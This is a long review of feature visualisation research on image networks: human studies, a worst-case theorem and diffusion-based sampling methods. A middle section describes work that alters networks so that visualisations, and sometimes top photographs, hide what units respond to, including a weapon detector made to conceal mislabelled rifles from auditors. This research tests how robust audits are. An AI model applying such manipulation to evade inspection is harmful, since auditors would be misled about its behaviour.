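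The synthetic images also excited their units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so they may show a response that never occurs in normal use. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images separate causes that occur together in photographs, such as dogs' eyes and dogs' faces. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of an image.

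They built each trial as follows:

1. Take a photograph that strongly excites a unit of InceptionV1.
2. Slide a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels over it and record the activation at each position.
3. Make one copy with the square where it reduces the activation most, and another with the square where the activation stays highest.
4. Show both copies beside nine strongly activating references, and ask which copy excites the unit more.

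For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, the first copy would have the eyes covered, and the participant should choose the other one. Both copies show the same scene, so overall resemblance to the references helps much less than before.

The experiment covered 18 units from nine layers. Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions, which differed only in the references: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or none.

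Participants were right in 67 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references (68% in the abstract), 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% without references. Each kind of image therefore improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Simply choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, without any information about the unit, was right in 63% of trials. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

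Photographs no longer helped participants more than synthetic images did. This suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from participants recognising similar scenes, which does not help when both queries show the same scene. The change from laboratory to online participants does not explain the result, because photographs again did better when the team repeated part of the 2020 experiment online. However, the covering task was so hard that accuracy for most units was at or just above chance whichever references participants saw, which left little room for differences. A square of fixed size may also cover a feature only partly or hide other things along with it. The result is good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of image are equally informative.

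### Larger models and weaker responses

The 2020 and 2021 studies used only InceptionV1, a 2014 network that researchers had used to develop much of feature visualisation. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original task on nine networks. They had two reasons to expect clearer units in larger networks. Larger networks have more units, which could reduce the need to store several features in one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

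The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images from the web. The researchers tested at least 84 randomly chosen units per network, with about 30 participants for each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

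Units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine networks, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. But small differences between networks mean little, because elimination helps more for some networks than for others. Participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but Colin and colleagues showed that this order reverses when each score is compared with the network's baseline from their control experiment.

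Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. One network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, and such training makes the plain search produce recognisable images. Synthetic references were significantly more helpful for this network than for the ordinary ResNet-50, but far less helpful than photographs. Researchers had tuned the synthetic method mainly on InceptionV1, which may have put it at a disadvantage on other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every design choice.

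In their most informative experiment, which used two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced the most extreme queries with ones from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations and left the references unchanged. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do, but accuracy with natural references dropped sharply at this level and fell further at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test synthetic references at the two lower percentiles, because accuracy had already been fairly low with the most extreme queries.

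The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the strongest responses came from a separate group of images, which would have made the references irrelevant to the new queries. Units that people found easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy for these queries. People who have seen a unit's strongest inputs can thus recognise others like them, but they have learned little about the rest of its tuning. With synthetic images, people could barely predict even the slightly weaker responses.

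In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to check the effect of scale on far more networks. They scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models, again with photographs as the explanation. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

### Newer visualisation methods

It is unclear whether photographs would also beat images from the visualisation methods that have appeared since 2021, because the main tests of these methods compare synthetic images with one another. *Sparks of Explainability* describes a test of MACO, which fixes the strengths of the waves in an image. The 174 participants did the covering task for output units using MACO images, images from the older method of Olah and colleagues, or no visualisation. The type of visualisation had a significant effect on accuracy, but no group saw photographs as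 references.

Two later evaluations also did not compare photographs with synthetic images as explanations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used real images only as a standard for judging synthetic ones. The blinded pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* asked four people and two AI models to rate generated images for 100 SAE latents, but included no photographs. The 2020 ranking of photographs and synthetic images therefore holds for the method of Olah and colleagues but remains untested for its successors. A direct test would show the newer images to one group and photographs to another, with queries from the middle of the activation range as well as the extremes.

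Colin and colleagues showed every participant a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of the regions responsible for the activation together, so their study cannot show which of these helps most. It contributes a task that participants cannot solve by elimination. Participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought a feature was present, or described the feature in their own words. The features were SAE latents from six vision transformers, and 377 participants passed the quality checks.

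On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, participants' clicks scored 86 for a standard transformer trained to classify images and 71 for DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose model of the same size class. But participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though their descriptions of the same feature agreed with each other less than for any other model.

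## Networks altered to produce misleading visualisations

Synthetic images may have helped participants less than photographs because networks process the two kinds of image differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They began with an extreme case, building networks in which a unit's visualisation has nothing to do with its response to photographs.

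### A circuit with two modes

InceptionV1 has an output unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier E, which receives the same image as the network and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. They then added three more units:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Each letter stands for a unit's activation, except k, which is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F. Suppose D = 3, F = 8 and k = 100. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = 0, C = 8 and A = 8, which matches F, the feather unit. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so B = 3, C = 0 and A = 3, which matches D, the doughnut unit. Activation maximisation on A therefore follows the derivatives of D and produces a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

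The circuit works because the search starts from noise and never produces an image that resembles a photograph, so E can distinguish search images from photographs at every step. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages of visualisation searches. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. It was just as accurate when they switched off the search's random transformations, even though this changed the images substantially.

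They could give every output unit another unit's visualisation by using one such circuit per unit. They could also replace D with a filter containing a chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.146% to 68.744%, because E occasionally misclassifies a photograph as synthetic.

Their second method needs no classifier. It works because synthetic images usually excite units much more strongly than photographs do. They added a term to each channel in one layer of a ResNet-50. The term stays at zero for photographs, but at higher activations it dominates and steers the search towards a picture of the researchers' choice. All 512 channels in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy on ImageNet did not change. The method also worked when the search started from a photograph instead of noise. On a network trained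 to resist adversarial changes, it needed a slight adjustment, which reduced accuracy from 63.924% to 63.784%.

### Alterations that leave the design intact

Anyone who inspects the network's design could notice these extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further. Between the usual starting images and a target image t, they trained the unit's activation to take the form

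a(x) = c − (γ/2)‖t − x‖²

where c and γ are constants. This is a hill with its top at t. Its derivative, γ(t − x), points straight at the target, so in the simplest form of gradient ascent each step of size ε multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ = 0.1, about half a percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second part of the training objective keeps the layer's activations on photographs close to their original values.

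They applied this to the wolf spider output of a ResNet-50, with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. The new visualisations showed the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the full composition. Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the wolf spider output separated wolf spiders from other images as well as it had before.

In another test, they trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and deliberately labelled assault rifles as harmless. A visualisation of the assault rifle direction would have helped an auditor find the fault. After they altered the network, the visualisation showed a gentoo penguin, but the detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless.

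Dataset search exposed both alterations. For the rifle direction, about 90 of the 100 most activating photographs stayed the same, and none of the 100 showed a gentoo penguin. For the spider unit, about 70 stayed the same, although a photograph of a Dalmatian became the most activating.

Someone who expects an auditor to check which photographs activate a unit most strongly can alter those results too. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes fine-tuning that changes a unit's top photographs while training the network to keep its original predictions. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) describes a method, ProxPulse, that changes both the top photographs and the synthetic images. It raises the activations of a layer's channels for all images in a small neighbourhood of a chosen photograph.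 In AlexNet, most channels of the altered layer ended up sharing the same top photographs and synthetic images. In one layer, the overall ranking of images by activation changed fairly little, so a unit's strongest inputs can change completely while most of its tuning remains.

ProxPulse may also be easier to notice because it can reduce the network's accuracy. When Bareeva and colleagues tried it on their wolf spider task, accuracy dropped to 69.03% in one setting and 58.51% in another. They were comparing it with their own competing method on a task of their own, but the results suggest that hiding a feature from both kinds of search lowers accuracy more.

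### Unaltered networks

All these alterations require access to the network's weights and a reason to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such manipulation may be rare and present their circuits as a proof of concept. A developer who studies their own network has little reason to worry about a hidden circuit, but the results still matter to them if ordinary networks also process synthetic images and photographs along different paths.

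To find out, the team compared activations in an unaltered InceptionV1, layer by layer. They studied output units, for which the right answer is known. Their measure was the Spearman correlation, which ranks the activations that each of two images produces in a layer and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over many pairs of images, it gives three numbers for each layer:

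- s_same, for two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- s_diff, for photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- s_vis, for a synthetic image and a photograph of the class it is meant to show

The score for the layer is then

(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

For example, if s_same is 0.30, s_diff is 0.20 and s_vis is 0.22, the score is 0.2. A cat visualisation scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

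Geirhos and colleagues drew ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each using Olah and colleagues' method. The similarity scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer asked whether the scores were low simply because synthetic images differ from the training data. The team recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two photographs of the same class from these collections much more similarly than it processed a visualisation and a photograph. An ordinary change of data is therefore not enough to explain the low scores.

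The team concludes that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images, which goes somewhat further than the measurement supports. The correlation counts every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the output unit. Photographs of cats may also share sofas and blurred backgrounds, which would raise s_same even if they aren't why the cat unit responds. A visualisation that showed only the relevant features would score lower for omitting these backgrounds. The formula also magnifies small differences when s_same and s_diff are close, although the team excluded layers where the gap was below 0.01. But missing backgrounds can hardly explain scores near zero in the middle layers, because many units there respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should activate the units for cats' ears and paws.

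A high score would not prove that a visualisation is right, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### Staying close to a photograph

If the trouble is that the search travels far from natural images, an obvious remedy is to start from a photograph and stay near it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) tests this remedy with a similar comparison of paths. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

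a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, preferably an early one. The penalty grows as the network's internal response moves away from its response to the photograph. With a suitable λ, the resulting images followed paths typical of their class, and on average they resembled photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. With λ = 0, the paths drifted towards those of ordinary visualisations even though the search had started from a photograph. A natural starting image is therefore not enough without something that holds the search near it.

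The similarity is high partly because the penalty and the check both use internal activations. The method also explains only what excites a unit in one particular photograph, and even that explanation can mislead. In one example, it added features of a school bus to a photograph of an iguana, although the iguana strongly inhibited the school bus unit. *Feature Accentuation* recommends showing only the regions that a separate method identifies as important to the unit in the original photograph.

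A prior based on natural statistics should also bring the paths closer together. Görgün and colleagues match the activations of a synthetic image to the distribution that real images produce, so their images should do better on the path check almost by design. A sufficiently realistic prior would also make the first circuit harder to build, since the classifier E depends on synthetic images being easy to recognise. But such a prior does not necessarily protect against fine-tuning. Bareeva and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their alteration also works against MACO, which uses a prior of this kind.

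### What a maximum can guarantee

Even a perfect search would leave most of a unit's behaviour undetermined. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume the visualisation gives the exact images with the lowest and highest activations, and the activation for each. The user must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

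Someone who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the main theorem, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a better result for neural networks in general. For any prediction rule and any visualisation, some network unit has exactly that visualisation and an activation that differs from the rule's prediction by at least half the range.

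The proof constructs two units with the same visualisation. In the simplest case, the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, and both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1. The first unit stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, one activation is 0 and the other is 1. Because the user has the same information about both units, they must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them. The user also cannot tell whether the activation is nearer to its minimum or its maximum. A network with ReLUs can compute both functions exactly, because they consist of straight segments.

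Stronger assumptions about f can rule out such pairs. If f is constant, or is a straight line with a single input, the two known points determine it. With two inputs, even a function whose graph is a flat plane can remain ambiguous. For example, x₁ and 1 − x₂ are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), yet at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Knowing that f always rises or is convex (curves only upwards) does not give a guarantee either. A known limit on how fast the activation can change may at least let the user tell which extreme the activation is nearer to, but the limit must be strict enough to keep the activation from covering its whole range in half the distance between the two extreme images, as it does in the proof.

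Ordinary image networks meet none of the helpful conditions. InceptionV1 takes about 150,000 numbers as input, its units combine them in highly nonlinear ways, and adversarial examples show that tiny changes to an input can sharply change a network's output.

The theorem describes the worst case, not how often training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could plausibly find. Participants in the earlier tests predicted extreme activations well above chance, so many real units must be more predictable than the worst case, at least near their extremes.

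The same argument applies to dataset search. A unit's top photographs pass the path check automatically because they are natural images, but they too show the unit's activation at only a few points.

If simple functions are easier to predict from their maximum, people should find units that behave more simply easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using people's results from earlier experiments. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and their score). How far the whole search departed from a straight line showed no such relationship with their scores. The researchers regard the evidence as preliminary.

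## Sampling natural images that excite a feature with a diffusion model

The image that excites a unit most does not show the rest of the unit's behaviour. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Guancheng Zhou and colleagues replace this image with a distribution of images. They look for the smallest change to the distribution of natural images that makes a feature more active on average, and use a diffusion model to sample from an approximation of the changed distribution. Their main test case is an SAE variant trained on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

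### The smallest change to the distribution of photographs

Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) the activation of the unit or latent. The explanation is a second distribution, q, and people look at samples from it. The mean activation under q has to reach a chosen level m, so that the samples show what excites the feature. Apart from that, q should stay as close to p as possible, so that people can recognise what they see. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

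KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The best q is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z(β)

where Z(β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This operation is known as exponential tilting. With β = 2, one extra unit of activation makes an image e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable relative to the others.

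To see why no other distribution does better, note that log[q_β(x)/p(x)] = βs(x) − log Z(β). Substituting this into the KL divergence of any candidate q gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s] − log Z(β)

where E_q[s] is the mean activation under q. That mean must be at least m, and a KL divergence is never negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z(β). Only the tilted distribution with mean m reaches this bound. Raising β raises the mean activation, so a simple numerical search finds the right β.

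An alternative to tilting is truncation, which keeps only the images whose activation is above a threshold, in their original proportions. Zhou and colleagues model dataset search this way. Suppose activations over natural images follow a standard normal distribution and the target mean is 2. Tilting with β = 2 shifts the whole distribution up by 2, which gives a KL divergence from the natural image distribution of β²/2 = 2.0 nats. Truncation reaches the same mean with a threshold of 1.57, which keeps 5.8% of the images. Each of these becomes about 17 times as probable, so the KL divergence is log 17.2, or about 2.84 nats.

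Truncation can never give a distribution closer to p than tilting does in this comparison, because tilting selects the closest distribution from a set that includes the truncated one. But the comparison assumes that a high average activation is the right requirement. The paper also proves that truncation gives the closest distribution to p if every image has to exceed the threshold. In the example, a third of the tilted samples have activations below 1.57. These samples are useful for studying the unit's tuning, but someone who only wants to see the feature clearly would rather not have them.

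### Problems with thresholds and single peaks

With truncation, many samples only just pass the threshold, which the paper calls boundary bias. In the example, 18% of the truncated samples lie within 0.1 of the threshold, compared with fewer than 6% of the tilted samples that pass it. Tilting also produces strong responses more often, with 16% of its samples exceeding an activation of 3, compared with 2% for truncation.

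Truncation is also unstable when the threshold changes. If the threshold rises slightly, some images that were possible become impossible, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is infinite. This can exaggerate the change, since the divergence is infinite even if those images are one in a million. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images, is more informative. Raising the mean activation from 2.0 to 2.1 in the example changes the distribution by about 0.21 with truncation and only 0.04 with tilting.

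Zhou and colleagues checked these effects in a toy problem with four clusters of points in a plane, where the activation depends only on a point's angle and ranges from 0 to 8. At a mean activation of 7, the total variation distance from p was 0.51 for tilting and 0.62 for truncation. At a mean of 5, it was 0.15 for tilting and 0.20 for truncation. Boundary bias hardly differed at the lower mean, with about 1% of the samples above the threshold falling within 0.05 of it for both methods. At the higher mean, the share was 0.8% for tilting and 1.9% for truncation.

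A threshold is only a rough model of dataset search, though. Someone who inspects the top nine of a million photographs sees extreme examples, not ones that barely qualify. The paper separately objects that this practice keeps returning a few extreme prototypes. Dataset search therefore tends to return either images that barely qualify or a few extreme prototypes, depending on how many images the researcher keeps. Drawing examples from several bands of activation, as Gorton did for InceptionV1, largely avoids both problems.

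Activation maximisation has a different weakness. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp[a(x) − λR(x)], but when there are many pixels, it can be unlike almost every sample from that distribution. For example, suppose the values of 1,000 pixels vary independently and normally around mid-grey, with equal standard deviations. The most probable image is plain grey, but samples look like static. They lie about √1000 standard deviations from the grey image, and the probability of a sample within half that distance is below 10⁻⁶⁰.

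### Guiding the diffusion model

Nobody can write down p for natural images, so a diffusion model stands in for it. Training adds noise to photographs in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate how to reverse them. Starting from pure noise and reversing every step then produces a new image. Zhou and colleagues add a push towards higher activation at each step, which requires no further training. They call the method EnergyDPS, short for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling. It works as follows:

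1. Draw an image of pure noise, x_N.
2. Run the diffusion network on the current image x_i. Its output u estimates which changes would make the noisy image more probable, and this gives a guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = [x_i + (1 − ᾱ_i)u] / √ᾱ_i

Here ᾱ_i is a known number that rises from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image.

3. Mix x_i with x̂₀ and add a little fresh noise, which gives a slightly cleaner image x′. Without the next step, the procedure would produce an ordinary sample from the diffusion model.
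4. Run the network under study on x̂₀ and compute the activation s(x̂₀). Backpropagate through both networks to find how the activation depends on x_i, and add the push:

x_{i−1} = x′ + ζ_i β ∂s(x̂₀)/∂x_i

where ζ_i is a step size.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

The activation comes from x̂₀ because the network under study learned from clean photographs, and its response to a half-noisy image would mean little.

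The paper describes EnergyDPS as a provably faithful sampler, but the proof applies to an idealised version. The exact push would depend on the average of exp(βs) over the finished pictures that x_i could still become. EnergyDPS instead uses a single guess at the finished picture, which early in the process is a blur of many possible pictures. The approximation is therefore probably worst while the overall layout is taking shape. A known alternative trains an extra network to predict the exact push, but the network would need new training for every latent, and an SAE can have thousands of them.

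In the DINOv3 experiments, the researchers also switched off the push whenever the activation exceeded a cap, so the samples are better understood as natural-looking images near a chosen activation than as accurate draws from q_β.

### The DINOv3 experiments

The researchers used a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. The layer outputs 768 channels at each position on a 16 by 16 grid. They trained a transcoder on a million ImageNet photographs. Here, a transcoder is an SAE whose encoder can also take in neighbouring positions. Only the 64 largest latents stay active at each position. To get one number per image, they added 0.3 times a latent's highest activation to 0.7 times its average positive activation, which reduced repetitive textures.

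They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, *Diffexplainer*, 2024), which adjusts a text prompt for an image generator. They tuned every method so that its images activated a latent about as strongly as the latent's four most activating photographs. The table gives averages over 100 randomly chosen latents with high activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are programs that score how good an image looks, and higher scores are better. For the human rating, four people saw four images at a time without knowing which method had produced them, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear the shared feature was from 1 to 4.

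| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 96 |

Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, also rated EnergyDPS highest, at 2.90 and 3.09. Raters' descriptions agreed with one another most for EnergyDPS, though only slightly more than for DiffExplainer.

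EnergyDPS's lead looks less secure in the individual ratings. One person gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The four people's listed scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS still comes first, but these averages don't match the headline figures. In a later layer, EnergyDPS and MACO had nearly the same QualiCLIP score (0.4283 and 0.4274).

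The paper's MACO baseline may also differ from the original method. The paper expands the acronym differently and describes a search over pixel values rather than the positions of waves. If the experiments used the method as described, they provide little evidence about MACO itself.

More fundamentally, none of these measures tests whether the pictures show what the latent responds to. The image-quality scores are calculated without reference to the latent, and the raters judged whether four pictures had something in common but did not predict how the latent would respond to a new photograph.

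One example shows the value of sampling at several activation levels. The four photographs that most activated one latent suggested tennis. Generated images with low activations had green surfaces and line markings like those of a court, but often no visible ball. At high activations, a tennis ball was always present and the surroundings varied more, so someone who looked only at the maximum would have missed the court.

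### Natural statistics without an image generator

Other researchers have avoided learned image models. When *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* introduced MACO in 2023, the most common hand-made method was failing on newer networks. For a vision transformer, its images contained far more fine-grained detail than photographs do. MACO prevents this by writing the waves that make up an image as

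z = r e^{iφ}

where r holds their strengths and φ their positions, or phases. It sets r to the average over ImageNet and optimises only φ. The choice rests on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on strength. MACO has half as many numbers to optimise and needs only two random alterations, cropping and added noise, instead of a dozen or more. But natural strengths are a weak constraint, since waves of the right strengths can still form a repetitive pattern.

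VITAL, the 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues, imposes a much stronger constraint. It starts from reference photographs: random members of a class for an output unit, or the most activating image patches for a hidden unit. It then stops trying to maximise the activation, and instead makes the generated image produce similar activations to the references in several layers. For each channel, the procedure is:

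1. Sort the channel's activations at all positions in each reference photograph, and average the sorted lists.
2. Sort the activations in the generated image in the same way.
3. Match the largest value with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.
4. Change the generated image to reduce the squared differences.

If a channel has activations (3, 1, 2) at three positions and the sorted reference values are 10, 20 and 30, the targets are (30, 10, 20). The error depends only on the mix of values, so the feature can appear anywhere in the image. Repeating it across the whole image produces too many high values and increases the error.

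Photographs that excite a hidden unit may also contain things the unit ignores, such as grass behind a bird when the unit responds to beaks. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each activation contributes to the unit's response, and multiplies the activation by that estimate. If the estimate is right, the grass has little effect on the match.

When VITAL produced class images for a ResNet-50, the network assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO. CLIP, which played no part in producing the images, recognised the class in 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. For a large vision transformer, these figures were 56.0%, 17.5% and 65.8%. In a study with 58 participants, their own descriptions were also closer to the true class name for VITAL's images than for those from the other methods.

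These are large improvements in recognisability, but the references may explain much of them. An image with the same internal statistics as photographs of candles will tend to look like a candle, even if the output unit relies mostly on something that appears beside candles. For hidden units, participants rated how well a visualisation matched highly activating image crops. VITAL's references are crops of the same kind, so it had an advantage in this task.

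### Searching over prompts

DiffExplainer optimises the prompt of a text-to-image diffusion model so that the generated images raise a chosen activation. Pennisi and colleagues start with a few adjustable tokens, which need not correspond to real words, and can add fixed words such as "the shape of". At each optimisation step, the diffusion model generates an image from fresh noise, and the network under study processes it. Backpropagation through both models then adjusts the tokens to increase the activation. The fresh noise keeps the prompt from working for only one image. The generator is a fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps, because backpropagation through hundreds would be too slow.

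This search produced a pattern of wood with no padlock when applied to the "padlock" output of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. Text-to-image models can draw padlocks, so the generator is unlikely to be the reason the padlock was missing. The result suggests that the classifier had learned to associate padlocks with the wooden doors and gates they hang on. VITAL would probably have produced a padlock, since its references would be photographs of padlocks.

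Pennisi and colleagues turned this into an automatic test. They generate ten images for each of the five hidden features that matter most to a class, and use a segmentation program to measure how much of each image the named object covers. If the average share is below a threshold, they count the feature as spurious.

Prompts work less well for features inside a network. For the DINOv3 latents, DiffExplainer's images reached fairly high activations but often showed something quite different from the most activating photographs. Zhou and colleagues, who developed a competing method, report only one case for *DEXTER*, which restricts the prompt to real words. On a latent that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, its highest activation was 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

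They explain such failures as an information bottleneck. For any distribution q with a mean activation of at least m,

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + KL(q‖q_β)

so if no prompt produces q_β, the best available q has to depart further from natural images. The inequality shows that limiting the search to prompts can't help, but it doesn't say how much it hurts. That depends on the feature. A prompt can easily ask for a padlock, but many textures and arrangements of shapes have no good description in words.

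### Latents compared with single units

Zhou and colleagues also applied EnergyDPS to 100 random units of DINOv3 and 100 random SAE latents. GPT-5.4 rated the images on the same scale from 1 to 4. The latents averaged 2.90 and the units 2.24, and 74% of latents but only 28% of units scored above 2.5. This fits the idea that superposition mixes several features in one unit. However, the only rater was an AI model, and asking for one shared concept penalises any unit that responds to several things, even when the images show all of them accurately.

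*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* makes a similar comparison inside the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Optimising for one unit produced a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers, and the unit's most activating images were of dogs, cats and bears. Optimising for one SAE latent produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its most activating images shared this diagonal composition but no common object, and the diagonal would have been hard to spot from those images alone. The evidence is a set of chosen examples judged by eye, and the optimised images drove the features well beyond their normal range.

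The search in this study had no image generator as a prior, so it depended heavily on its starting image. When it started from noise, it produced only more noise. The researchers therefore started from an image that Stable Diffusion generated while they artificially strengthened the chosen feature. For a latent that responded to people, these starting images were mostly plain grey-blue, yet the search turned them into human figures, so the figures must have come from the search. At one stage of the generation process, however, the search failed for the same latent, and the result still resembled its starting image.

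### Can a prior hide what a unit responds to?

Both the MACO paper and Görgün and colleagues object that when an image comes from a learned generator, nobody can tell which parts come from the network under study. The formula for tilting makes this objection precise. If two images x and y have the same activation, then

q_β(x)/q_β(y) = p(x)/p(y)

In other words, the prior alone decides between images that the unit does not distinguish.

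Suppose the grass unit in Geirhos and colleagues' example has an activation of 1 for images with grass and 0 for all others. Grass appears in 10% of photographs, half of those also show a cow, and no other photographs contain cows. With β = 4, grass appears in 86% of the tilted samples and cows in 43%, up from 5%. Someone who sees only a few of these samples could easily mistake the unit for a cow detector.

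A large set of samples gives some protection against mistaking a grass feature for a cow feature, because half of the grassy images have no cow. A single best image would not show this. But if grass never appeared without a cow, no number of natural images could show which of the two excites the feature. Only an unnatural image could, such as a photograph with the cow edited out.

In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, very different images excited a latent by about the same amount. The researchers added a second source of guidance, a prompt about a great white shark, while keeping the latent's activation between 16.1 and 17.7. The content of the images changed markedly as they matched the prompt more closely. Guiding the samples towards a reference photograph had a similar effect. The researchers take this as a reason not to add an outside goal such as a class label. But the result implies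 that a natural prior also has considerable influence over which of the possible images people see.

They tested the prior's influence by replacing their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 images of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. They conclude that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. The small size of these drops should worry users of the scores, because a model that has learned only faces is poorly suited to drawing wings or tennis balls, yet it still scored higher than MACO on both measures. The MACO researchers foresaw this problem and left learned priors out of their benchmark because such methods would inevitably score well on realism.

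There is also evidence that guidance can overcome the prior. For a latent that seemed to respond to heart shapes, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the generated images were from ordinary samples of the diffusion model. The distance was 0.3 between two sets of ordinary samples, 29.7 when guidance raised the mean activation to 6.2, and 64.7 at a mean of 16.2. The latent clearly affected the images, but this measure cannot separate the changes that excited it from those that accompanied them. The missing padlock is stronger evidence because the result of that search was contrary to what the class name suggests.

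The opposite error is also possible. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, a natural prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network. Comparing samples from several priors would help identify what each prior contributes, but the priors may all miss the same images. For example, if they all learned from ordinary photographs, they will all tend to show cows with grass.

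## BERT neurons whose top sentences change with the corpus

Using real inputs avoids doubts about what an image generator has added, but the results can depend heavily on which inputs are collected. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for text by applying dataset search to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Many neurons seemed to stand for one clear concept in one corpus (a collection of texts) and for a different concept in another.

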